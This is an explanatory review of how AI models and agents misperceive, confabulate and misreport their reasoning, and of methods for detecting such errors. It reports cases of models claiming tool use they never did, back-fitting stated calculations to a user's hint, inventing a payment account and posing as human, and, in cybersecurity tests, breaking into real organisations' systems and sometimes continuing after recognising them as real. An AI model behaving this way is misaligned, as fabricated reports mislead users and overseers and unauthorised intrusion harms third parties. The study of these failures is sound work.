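The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it learned to add through training on the answers, which produced whatever internal method worked. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, whose explanations also draw on a general idea of how such answers come about. But the model explained its method only after answering, so the example doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer would be equally wrong. The tracing method also captures only part of a model's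 computation, and the researchers chose examples where it worked well.

The same researchers did find that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can be false. They gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and apparently guessed. In another, the user said that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Changing the user's answer changed the supposed calculation to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model's stated calculation matched its internal one, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

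### Claims of actions that never happened

Models sometimes invent actions, such as using a calculator they don't have. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one case, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented details. A plausible account of an action is not evidence that the action took place. Similarly, models' descriptions of missing images can read like descriptions of real ones.

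Transluce suggested that one cause may be the software's deletion of o3's chain of thought after each reply. When a user asks how the model got an answer, it can no longer read its earlier reasoning, and it may produce a plausible explanation instead of stating that it has no record. Participants in the face experiment also built explanations from what was in front of them, but they had made a choice, whereas o3 had never run the code.

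### When the model needs the chain

A common reply to the hint tests is that they use the wrong kind of task. A model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate steps, whatever it writes in its chain of thought. If a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the chain has to contain some of the computation that produces the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and distinguished chains that carry out a computation from chains that merely justify an answer.

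In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, GPT-5 added about 2,000 numbers in one turn, and it is hard to see how it could have done so if its written steps had played no part. Islam and colleagues' sycophancy experiment also fits this argument, because giving models back their own correct reasoning helped much more on maths problems than on pathology questions, though guessing may explain part of that difference.

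Models differ in how hard a task must be before they need to write out their steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this by giving models filler tokens, meaningless text that provides more room for internal computation without any written reasoning. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on a multiplication task without filler and 100% with it. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the steps it describes.

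Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain can omit something that influenced that answer. For example, an agent might need to write out calculations to compare ten suppliers, and the calculations might be accurate, but the chain could still omit that it compared only the suppliers at the top of the page. Accepting a preselected subscription requires no calculation, so the agent's chain of thought is a particularly weak guide to why it clicked "Continue".

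## Methods for detecting reasoning and perception errors

An agent's explanation may leave out the cause of an error, so developers need other evidence. They can change the agent's input and run it again, ask the same question many times, read the model's internal activations, or check the steps of a run. These methods require different kinds of access to the model, and each misses errors that another might catch.

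### Changing the input

Testers can look for errors by editing the input and comparing the answers before and after. The answer should change if the edit alters something relevant and stay the same otherwise.

| Change | Correct response | Sign of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the image | Say that the image is missing | A confident description (a mirage) |
| Swap in an image with a different right answer | A different answer | The same answer, as if from the language prior |
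| Reorder the options | The same option | A preference for a position |
| Raise or lower an irrelevant number | The same estimate | An estimate that follows the number (anchoring) |
| Preselect a different option | The same choice | A default effect |

For order, anchors and defaults, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because a systematic shift in either direction is an error. (Hint tests work in the same way, but also check whether the model mentions the hint.)

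A model may respond differently to identical inputs, so a difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Suppose the agent in the cartridge example accepts the subscription in 45 of 50 runs with "Yes" preselected and in 10 of 50 with "No" preselected. The difference is 70 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, which is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

Removing the image can also show roughly whether the model uses it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ran models with and without the image and called a response "mirage-like" if the answer was the same both times and the wording was very similar. This rule will sometimes be wrong, since a model can reach the same answer by looking at the image or by guessing. A better test is to swap in an image that changes the right answer, though a model that changes its answer can still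 be wrong.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used paired inputs to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models compared two texts, reversing the order changed the choice in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases respectively. A model choosing at random would change its choice half the time, so a tester has to check whether the model favours one position. The evidence of position bias is clearer for opinion questions with several options, where all three models chose the first option 77 to 79% of the time, against 36.8% expected by chance.

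In one set of judgement tests covering anchoring and other biases, the average answer moved by only 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Larger shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average like this, so it helps to report each bias separately.

For an agent, the tester can save the context just before a decision, edit it, and have the model write its next tool call without carrying it out. This avoids placing dozens of real orders. The method won't catch an error that occurs with both the original and edited contexts, such as misreading a button whichever option is preselected.

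### Repeated sampling

A model's uncertainty sometimes shows in how much its answers vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that was asked the same question repeatedly, about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily "confabulations", a different use of the word from the psychological one.

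Counting different sentences would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. **Group.** Another language model checks pairs of answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
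3. **Add up.** The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1.
4. **Compute the entropy.**

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum is over the groups. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can be the share of answers in each group, which worked about as well.

Suppose a model reads the button in the cartridge example ten times. Five answers mean "Place order", three mean "Order placed" and two mean "Processing". Then

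SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 nats if they are identical (−1 × ln 1) to 2.30 nats if each has a different meaning (ln 10).

But the entropy is also 0 if all ten answers are "Order placed" and the order wasn't placed. Like the variance in the tower example, semantic entropy measures only scatter, so it misses systematic errors. Models shown a five-legged dog almost always answered "four", which would give an entropy close to zero. A default effect can also look like confidence. If an agent accepts a preselected subscription nine times out of ten, the entropy is only 0.33.

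Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with open models from 2023. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The wrong answers included consistent errors, which the method can't detect, so it would probably score higher on unstable answers alone. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors with them, so the result mostly concerns gaps in knowledge.

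The grouping step can also raise false alarms. A model asked for the start date of a television service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. Farquhar and colleagues' system put these answers in different groups, although both were correct.

Long answers take extra steps to compare because two versions may cover different facts. One method, tested on biographies written by GPT-4, splits each text into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it takes many extra model calls.

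### Reading internal activations

A probe can check an answer while the model is writing it, without sampling anything else. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. For each token, the probe takes the model's activations h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. An invented name may stretch over several tokens, so the highest p among them counts as its score.

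To get training examples for the probes, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for the entities in models' answers and label each one as real or invented. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers used these imperfect labels both to train the probes and to score them. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to make detection easier, but it may change what the model writes.

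| Test | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (new to the probe) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths (new to the probe) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The result for maths is surprising because these solutions contain few names or dates to invent. The probes may have learned a more general sign that an answer is wrong. However, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

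Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 makes many errors. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, the best probes catch about 70% of the invented ones. If one entity in 20 is invented, correct flags make up 3.5% of all entities (0.05 × 0.7) and false ones 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), so only 27% of flags are correct. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score got too high. A threshold strict enough to meaningfully reduce invented answers also blocked about half of the correct ones, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use. The probes also aren't designed to catch false relations between real things, such as a real discovery credited to the wrong scientist.

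#### Probes for mirages

A model can ignore an image it has received, and this is hard to detect from its answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether the model's activations reveal it. They paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not. The two wordings share an image and ask nearly the same question, so a probe of the activations can't rely on the topic to tell them apart. The table shows the probe's accuracy for two open models, where guessing would score 50%. VQA-RAD contains questions about medical scans, and the other two benchmarks contain expert-level questions with more informative text.

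| Model and benchmark | Classifier reading the answer's text | Probe, run with image | Probe, difference between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

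The probes in the last column subtract the model's activations without the image from its activations with it. Their high scores may partly reflect how the researchers defined a mirage, because the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image. These probes also save little work, since a developer who runs the model twice can compare the two answers. The probes that need only the ordinary run are more useful but much less accurate, and on MedXpertQA the one for Ovis barely outperformed the text classifier.

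Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the question's wording. In the other, it behaves as if it had a false image. To tell how much the wording helps, they calculated

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of VQA-RAD's questions about scans therefore made the right answer less likely on average, so mirages there are harder to explain as guesses from the text. If the distinction is right, removing easily guessed questions from training would address only the first kind. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not test whether altering the activations changed the model's behaviour.

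Their main tests used questions from the same benchmarks as the training, so accuracy could be lower on a new kind of question. Hong and Quan's probes had the much easier task of recognising a blank image.

#### Probes and steering for cognitive biases

Huang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 97.8% for probes covering four families of bias. However, the probes had to distinguish two kinds of prompt. For option order, one prompt included a suggestion that items listed first may deserve more attention, and the other included a warning that order doesn't indicate quality. A probe could succeed by detecting which advice the prompt contained, whether or not the model's answer was biased. The researchers had recognised this problem in an earlier version, where only one prompt contained advice. Giving both prompts similar advice reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

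They also tried to reduce bias by changing the activations, a method called steering. They averaged the difference v between the activations under the two prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was running:

h′ = h − α · v

With the best settings, biased answers became 26 to 32% less frequent. Llama lost less than 1 point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when the researchers steered it against judgement biases, 10.8 when they steered it against biases about how information is presented, and about 1 point or less when they steered it against stereotypes or a preference for the first option.

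Learned directions did only 1.6% better than random ones at reducing bias, and a direction learned for one family of bias worked about as well on the others. I think much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the model's usual answers rather than from removing a specific bias.

When Huang and colleagues trained probes on one model's activations and tested them on another's, the probes scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they checked text written by a different model. The results are compatible because Obeso and colleagues ran that text through the model the probe was trained on, while Huang and colleagues applied the probe to a different model's activations, where the same position in the activation vector may represent something else.

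### Checking reasoning one step at a time

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers can train one on steps that people have marked as right or wrong, or on scores generated automatically. Math-Shepherd generates these scores by having a model continue the solution several times from each step and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. A wrong step can still score well if the model continuing the solution usually corrects it later.

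ProcessBench tests how well models find mistakes in maths solutions. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each faulty solution, and the model has to find that step or confirm that the solution is correct.

This method suits maths because the problem and the steps usually contain everything needed to check them, whereas an agent's trajectory may not. In the cartridge example, the error is in the description of the screenshot, so nothing in the text would lead a text-only verifier to reject the conclusion that the order went through.

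### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the task of finding which step developers should fix after an agent fails. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each.

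The experts had to imagine how each run would have continued after a correction. This is difficult when a run contains several mistakes, as in the cartridge example. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels at first and settled these cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o try to find the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, checking one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Checking one step at a time was best for finding the decisive step, but with an accuracy of only 14.2%. Averaged over the same two kinds of log, random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%. Accuracy on steps fell to almost zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

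Models have improved considerably since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer ones on part of Who&When with simple prompts:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
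| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages for long logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, so Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more log than Opus 5. Identifying the agent is still much easier than identifying the step, especially in long logs.

More elaborate methods help weaker judges. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failure, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two top-ten lists, so a later step reported five shared films instead of six. Following the links between these steps showed that the table was correct and the comparison was the decisive error.

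With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the responsible agent in 72.3% of all 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model found the exact step in 43.5% of failures with the best competing method, and in only 17.9% when it read the whole log at once. Deng and colleagues also used DeFA's diagnoses to improve agents' instructions, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points compared with the standard version of the same procedure. The diagnoses were therefore useful even though many were probably wrong.

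Failure attribution needs a run that is known to have failed, unlike the restart monitor that Lee proposed for runs in progress.

#### When the benchmark reveals the answer

Who&When Pro is a newer and larger benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause is known without relying on experts' judgement. On 300 of its text trajectories, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time. But the simpler method of reading the whole log found it 69.7% of the time, nearly four times its rate on the original dataset, so the inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

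In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at each step separately, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. Given only the agent's reasoning, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of runs of another. In all but one of the first system's runs, the written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without using the text.

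To test whether model judges relied on where the reasoning stopped, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the stopping point but not the error. The accuracy of judges trained on the benchmark's labels fell by 31 to 99 points, from at least 99.7%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points, but had started at only 58.8% and 57.2%. The trained judges had learned a pattern specific to the benchmark that would not help them judge real failures.

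A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains both inserted and natural errors. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate overall, at 50.3%. The classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but much lower on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The two kinds of error partly come from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap. Still, anyone choosing a judge for real failures should check its accuracy on natural errors.

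Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on small open models to pick out the decisive step from the activations. On short logs, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was right 47.6% of the time, while the model itself reached at most 14.3% with any of three prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the information but does not output it. Strengthening the link between the parts of the network that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer raised the model's accuracy to 30.2%. However, only the probes learned from labelled examples, so some of their advantage over the prompted model may come from superficial patterns in where and how errors appear, as with Xu and Gao's classifier.

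### Self-checking and shared errors

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues tested a strong version of this check. They gave the model several of its own answers, along with solved examples, and asked for the probability that its main answer was true. This method had an AUROC of 0.698, well below the 0.790 for semantic entropy. The score seemed to rise with model size, so newer models may do better. But asking models to double-check hardly helped on altered images and had mixed results in the long adding task.

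A second model can act as judge instead, but it helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. The share of steps with an undetected error is

undetected errors = agent's error rate × share of those errors that the judge misses

Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its steps. If the judge misses 20% of these errors, 2% of all steps contain an undetected error. If the judge tends to misread the same screenshots as the agent and misses 80% of the errors, the figure is 8%. Developers can't tell from a judge's accuracy on a general benchmark how many of their agent's errors it will miss, because the benchmark's errors may come from other agents. They would have to measure the judge's accuracy on errors made by the agent they want to check.

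Model judges also have biases. Developers give them the same kind of text comparisons in which order changed up to 66% of choices. Running each comparison in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts would reduce this problem. Persuasive arguments are harder to guard against, since models in the probability experiments gave way most often to a wrong solution that another model had written.

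If the judge receives only the agent's log, it may accept a false description of a screenshot for the same reason that a step verifier would. Giving the judge the screenshot helps if the judge reads the button correctly. The safest way to check the cartridge order is to look at the shop's list of orders, because neither model wrote it.

| Method | Access needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
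| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the input | Editable input and repeated runs | Mirages, reliance on the language prior, anchoring, order and default effects | Errors that occur in both versions |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to one question and a model to group them | Unstable guesses | Errors that the model repeats consistently |
| Probes | Internal activations and labelled examples | Errors similar to those in training, such as invented names | Unfamiliar errors, and often false relations between real things |
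| Step verifiers | Written steps, and usually a trained scoring model | Faulty calculations and inferences | False observations that the text doesn't contradict |
| Failure attribution | The full log of a run known to have failed | The responsible agent and, less reliably, the decisive step | Errors in runs that nobody has identified as failures, and many steps in long logs |
| Self-checks | Another call to the same model | Slips that the model recognises on a second look | Errors that it makes again when checking |
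| Model judges | A second model, with the log and any images | Errors that the judge doesn't share | Shared misreadings and persuasive wrong arguments |
| Outside records | Independent data, such as a shop's order list | False claims about completed actions | Anything the record doesn't cover |

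## What these errors do when an agent acts

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent that acts on a wrong answer may change the page, account or machine that it observes next. In the cartridge example, the agent believed that its order had gone through, so it mistook the subscription panel for one more message to clear and clicked "Continue". If the shop then displayed "Thank you! Your cartridges are on their way", the agent would naturally take this confirmation of the new subscription as proof of the one-time purchase.

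The agent would have read this last page correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it. It had changed the account by acting on its original misreading, so the page seemed to confirm that misreading.

### Eight kinds of error on a screen

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate apps and websites through screenshots. It groups similar failures into eight types, four of perception and four of reasoning, and calls them all hallucinations. This is much broader than using the word for false statements about an image. The examples in the table are invented.

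| Type | What the agent gets wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception: screen state | The status of the whole page | It takes the basket page for an order confirmation |
| Perception: existence | Whether an element is there | It tries to click a "Track order" button that isn't on the page |
| Perception: attribute | An element's look, function or availability | It takes a greyed-out button for a working one |
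| Perception: relation | How elements belong together | It matches the black cartridge with the price of the colour one beside it |
| Reasoning: instruction | An explicit instruction for this step | Told to tick the terms box, it clicks "Place order" |
| Reasoning: context | Consistency with the history, the permitted actions or its own reasoning | It writes that it will decline the subscription, then clicks "Continue" |
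| Reasoning: logic | An inference | It concludes that delivery is free because the basket holds two items |
| Reasoning: fact | Knowledge about the world | It claims that every printer accepts this cartridge |

These types often occur together, so the experts who labelled the examples could give one failure several labels.

Jin and colleagues also define when an action counts as an error at all. Let s be the information the agent has, a the action it favours and a\* the best action available to someone with the same information. The action a is a hallucination if

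π(a | s) > π(a\* | s) and Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) > δ

Here π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action, Q is how well the task is expected to go after that action, and δ is a tolerance for small differences. Suppose that ticking the terms box would lead to a successful order 95% of the time, and clicking "Continue" 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 20 points, an agent that prefers "Continue" is hallucinating. Nobody can calculate Q for a real website, so Jin and colleagues use the judgement of experts who see only what the agent saw. By this standard, an agent that acts sensibly on a misleading screen has made no error, even if the task ends badly.

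### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In 1990, the psychologist James Reason divided human errors differently. In a slip, the plan is right but the person does something else, such as typing the right number into the wrong box. In a lapse, the person forgets part of the plan. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong.

An agent that decides to decline the subscription and then clicks "Continue" makes something like a slip. If it forgets the terms box because its program has dropped the earlier screenshot, that resembles a lapse, although a person can often recall a forgotten step and the agent can't. Clicking "Continue" in the original example was a mistake in Reason's sense, because the agent meant to click it. In the HalluClear scheme, the same failure starts with a perception error. The categories in the two schemes therefore don't match one to one, because Reason's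 are based on how the action relates to the plan and HalluClear's on how the agent's belief relates to the evidence.

Reason's division helps predict which errors an agent could notice. People tend to catch slips more easily than mistakes, because the result of a slip differs from what they intended. An agent that clicks the wrong button may likewise get a page it didn't expect. The cartridge agent had no such sign of its error, because the page matched its expectations.

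The causes are probably less alike. People typically slip during practised routines, when their attention is elsewhere. A model may click in the wrong place because it can't locate the button accurately, however much computation it spends on the step.

### How often perception is to blame

Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations that agents face, such as where to click next or what a robot's camera shows. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 58.5% correctly. The researchers then analysed a sample of the wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro:

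| Domain | Accuracy | Most common error | Share of analysed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 34.5% | Failing to locate the right element | 78% |
| Games | 68.0% | Misreading the state of the game | 71% |
| Robotics | 51.0% | Confusing spatial relations | 65% |
| Spatial planning | 61.0% | Misjudging another viewpoint | 62% |
| First-person video | 64.0% | Misperceiving motion | 39% |

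The researchers wrote the categories by hand, had Gemini sort the errors into them, and reviewed 100 of the assignments. A Gemini model was therefore classifying a Gemini model's errors, using reasoning that the tested model had given on request, which can omit the real cause of an answer. The questions also somewhat favoured perception errors, because many of the wrong options were near misses. An option that is only a short distance on the screen from the right one mainly tests whether the model can locate things.

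Tests that ask single questions can't show what happens after an error. In *AGENTVISTA*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 209 longer tasks that combined photographs or screenshots with web searches and programming. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 27.3%. They used Gemini 3 Flash to assign one error type to each failed attempt by four models. Visual misidentification was the most common error for all four, followed by invented facts.

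In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to identify a university basketball arena. It misread a blurred logo on the floor and settled on the wrong university, then treated general features of the building, such as its roof trusses, as evidence for that choice. In another, it failed to recognise the novelist Donna Tartt in a bookshop window. It then compared how long other authors' books had stayed on the bestseller list and named one of those authors. These searches could not have led to the right answer, because Tartt was not among the candidates.

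The agents could crop and enlarge the images, but this made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro. With search tools alone, it solved 26.3% of the tasks, only two tasks fewer than with the full set of tools. Su and colleagues found that models could often zoom in on the right place and still fail to recognise a blurred or subtle detail.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,590 tasks based on short first-person videos. In one kind of task, a simulated customer refers to a bottle in the video and asks the agent to add a related wine to a shopping cart. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, completing an average of 35% of the tasks. Perception errors and faulty logic caused most of the failures. People had recorded which visual details each task depended on, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's own explanation when they analyzed the failures. They also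 counted "risky operations", in which the agent changed data that the user had not asked it to change.

All these benchmarks require vision by design. Su and colleagues, for instance, chose images with small but important details and removed tasks that a model could solve from the prompt alone. The results are good evidence that perception is a weak point in such tasks, but not that it causes most agent failures in ordinary office work.

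*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) used a more direct test that didn't rely on labels. It replaced the pictures in four puzzles with diagrams made of text characters. GPT-5 did far better with text on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate, so its main difficulty had been reading the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were mixed, and the open models did poorly with both formats. On a matchstick puzzle, every model did better with the picture, probably because the text version distorted the shapes of the digits.

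### Repeating an action that didn't work

VisGym contains 17 interactive tasks, including mazes, jigsaws and moving a robot arm. After every action, the model receives a new image and a short message, such as a warning that it has hit a wall. The best of the 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in only 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe what went wrong in each trajectory and sorted the descriptions into recurring types. One was the action loop, in which a model repeats an operation, such as rotating an object by the same angle instead of making smaller turns as it approaches the target. Models also ignored feedback, and some kept moving into a wall after receiving a message that they had hit it. Others stopped before reaching the goal.

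A loop can start easily when an action has no effect. The next screenshot looks like the last one, so a model that doesn't register the failure has little reason to act differently. If it repeats a failed action with probability p each time, it will average 1/(1 − p) attempts before trying something else. That is 2 attempts if p is 0.5, but 20 if p is 0.95, which would use up every step allowed in an easy VisGym task. The record of failed attempts might also raise p, much as models in the adding task made more errors when their context already contained errors.

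When Wang and colleagues removed the messages in four tasks and left only the images, average performance fell for all four models they tested. Models evidently have trouble telling from the image alone whether an action worked. Performance generally peaked when the context held about four turns of history and fell when it held the full history, possibly because old images were no longer accurate.

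### When the screenshot is at fault

A false statement about a screen doesn't prove that the model misread it, because the program around the model may have supplied the wrong image. Li, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, examined software problems in 34 agents that work with images, sound or other non-text input. They identified 158 bugs specific to such agents, of which 37 affected the record of the environment that the program prepares for the model:

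| Problem with the record | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Missing | 6 |
| In the wrong format | 8 |
| Wrong, incomplete or outdated | 9 |
| Objects labelled wrongly or not at all | 10 |
| Different records of the same situation | 4 |

Li and colleagues describe two timing problems. The page may change after the program takes a screenshot, so that the model's action no longer fits, or the program may take the next screenshot before the page has finished responding. In the second case, an agent's order could go through, but the agent would receive an image of the old page, report that nothing had changed, and order again. This would look like an action loop, even though the model had read every image correctly.

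Such timing faults were the root cause of only one of the 158 bugs. Wrong or badly labelled records more often came from programs that overlooked objects that had just appeared or were moving. Li and colleagues attributed 33 bugs, about a fifth, to the limits of the language model itself.

That fraction can't show how often apparent misperceptions are really software faults, because the study drew on reports to developers, and people are more likely to report a crash than a misread label. Crashes made up 83 of the 158 bugs. But developers can tell whether the model misread the screen in a particular failure if they keep the exact image it received. In the cartridge example, the model misread the image if it showed a greyed-out "Place order" button, but read it correctly if the program had somehow sent one that showed "Order placed".

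### An agent in charge of a shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent's instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could take notes, search the web and talk to customers.

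According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop run by the agent lost money over time, and employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the agent only noted the request.

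Both failures were costly, but they have little else in common. The agent invented the payment account and could have discovered the error by checking whether any money arrived. Selling the cubes at a loss need not have involved a false belief. The agent could have known what they cost and still given in to the customers, in which case better perception would not have prevented the loss. One shop run by one model can't show how common either failure is, and Anthropic did not compare the agent with a human shopkeeper facing the same mischievous customers.

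### Real targets in a supposed simulation

A false belief had much more serious effects in tests of hacking ability, where Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

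The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. It set no limits on where they could search. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests, the internet was in fact available. The three incidents involved three models:

| Model | What it inferred at first | Evidence against this | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the fictional target's name was the intended target | It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real | It continued, in two runs because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise |
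| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The online services it used were simulated | It had noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and outside computers then ran its harmful software | It continued and took those computers for scripted parts of the test |
| An internal research model (one run) | The machines it reached were simulated | One of them belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

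Mythos 5 considered the right explanation early on but then rejected it. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it thought the date, 2026, showed that the environment was staged. The organisations and the date were both real. A model learns from text that ends at some date, so it should expect later dates and unfamiliar names in the real world too, which makes them very weak evidence of a simulation.

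The initial belief was more reasonable. Suppose a model reads the prompt and puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Designers of such tests add realistic details, so finding a convincing website might be only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. That lowers the odds to 5,000 to 1. A stronger clue, ten times as likely on the real internet, then lowers them to 500 to 1, which still strongly favours a simulation.

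But the better explanation doesn't settle whether to continue. If p is the probability that the target is real, B the value of completing the test and C the cost of attacking a real organisation, continuing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) · B > p · C, which means p < B / (B + C)

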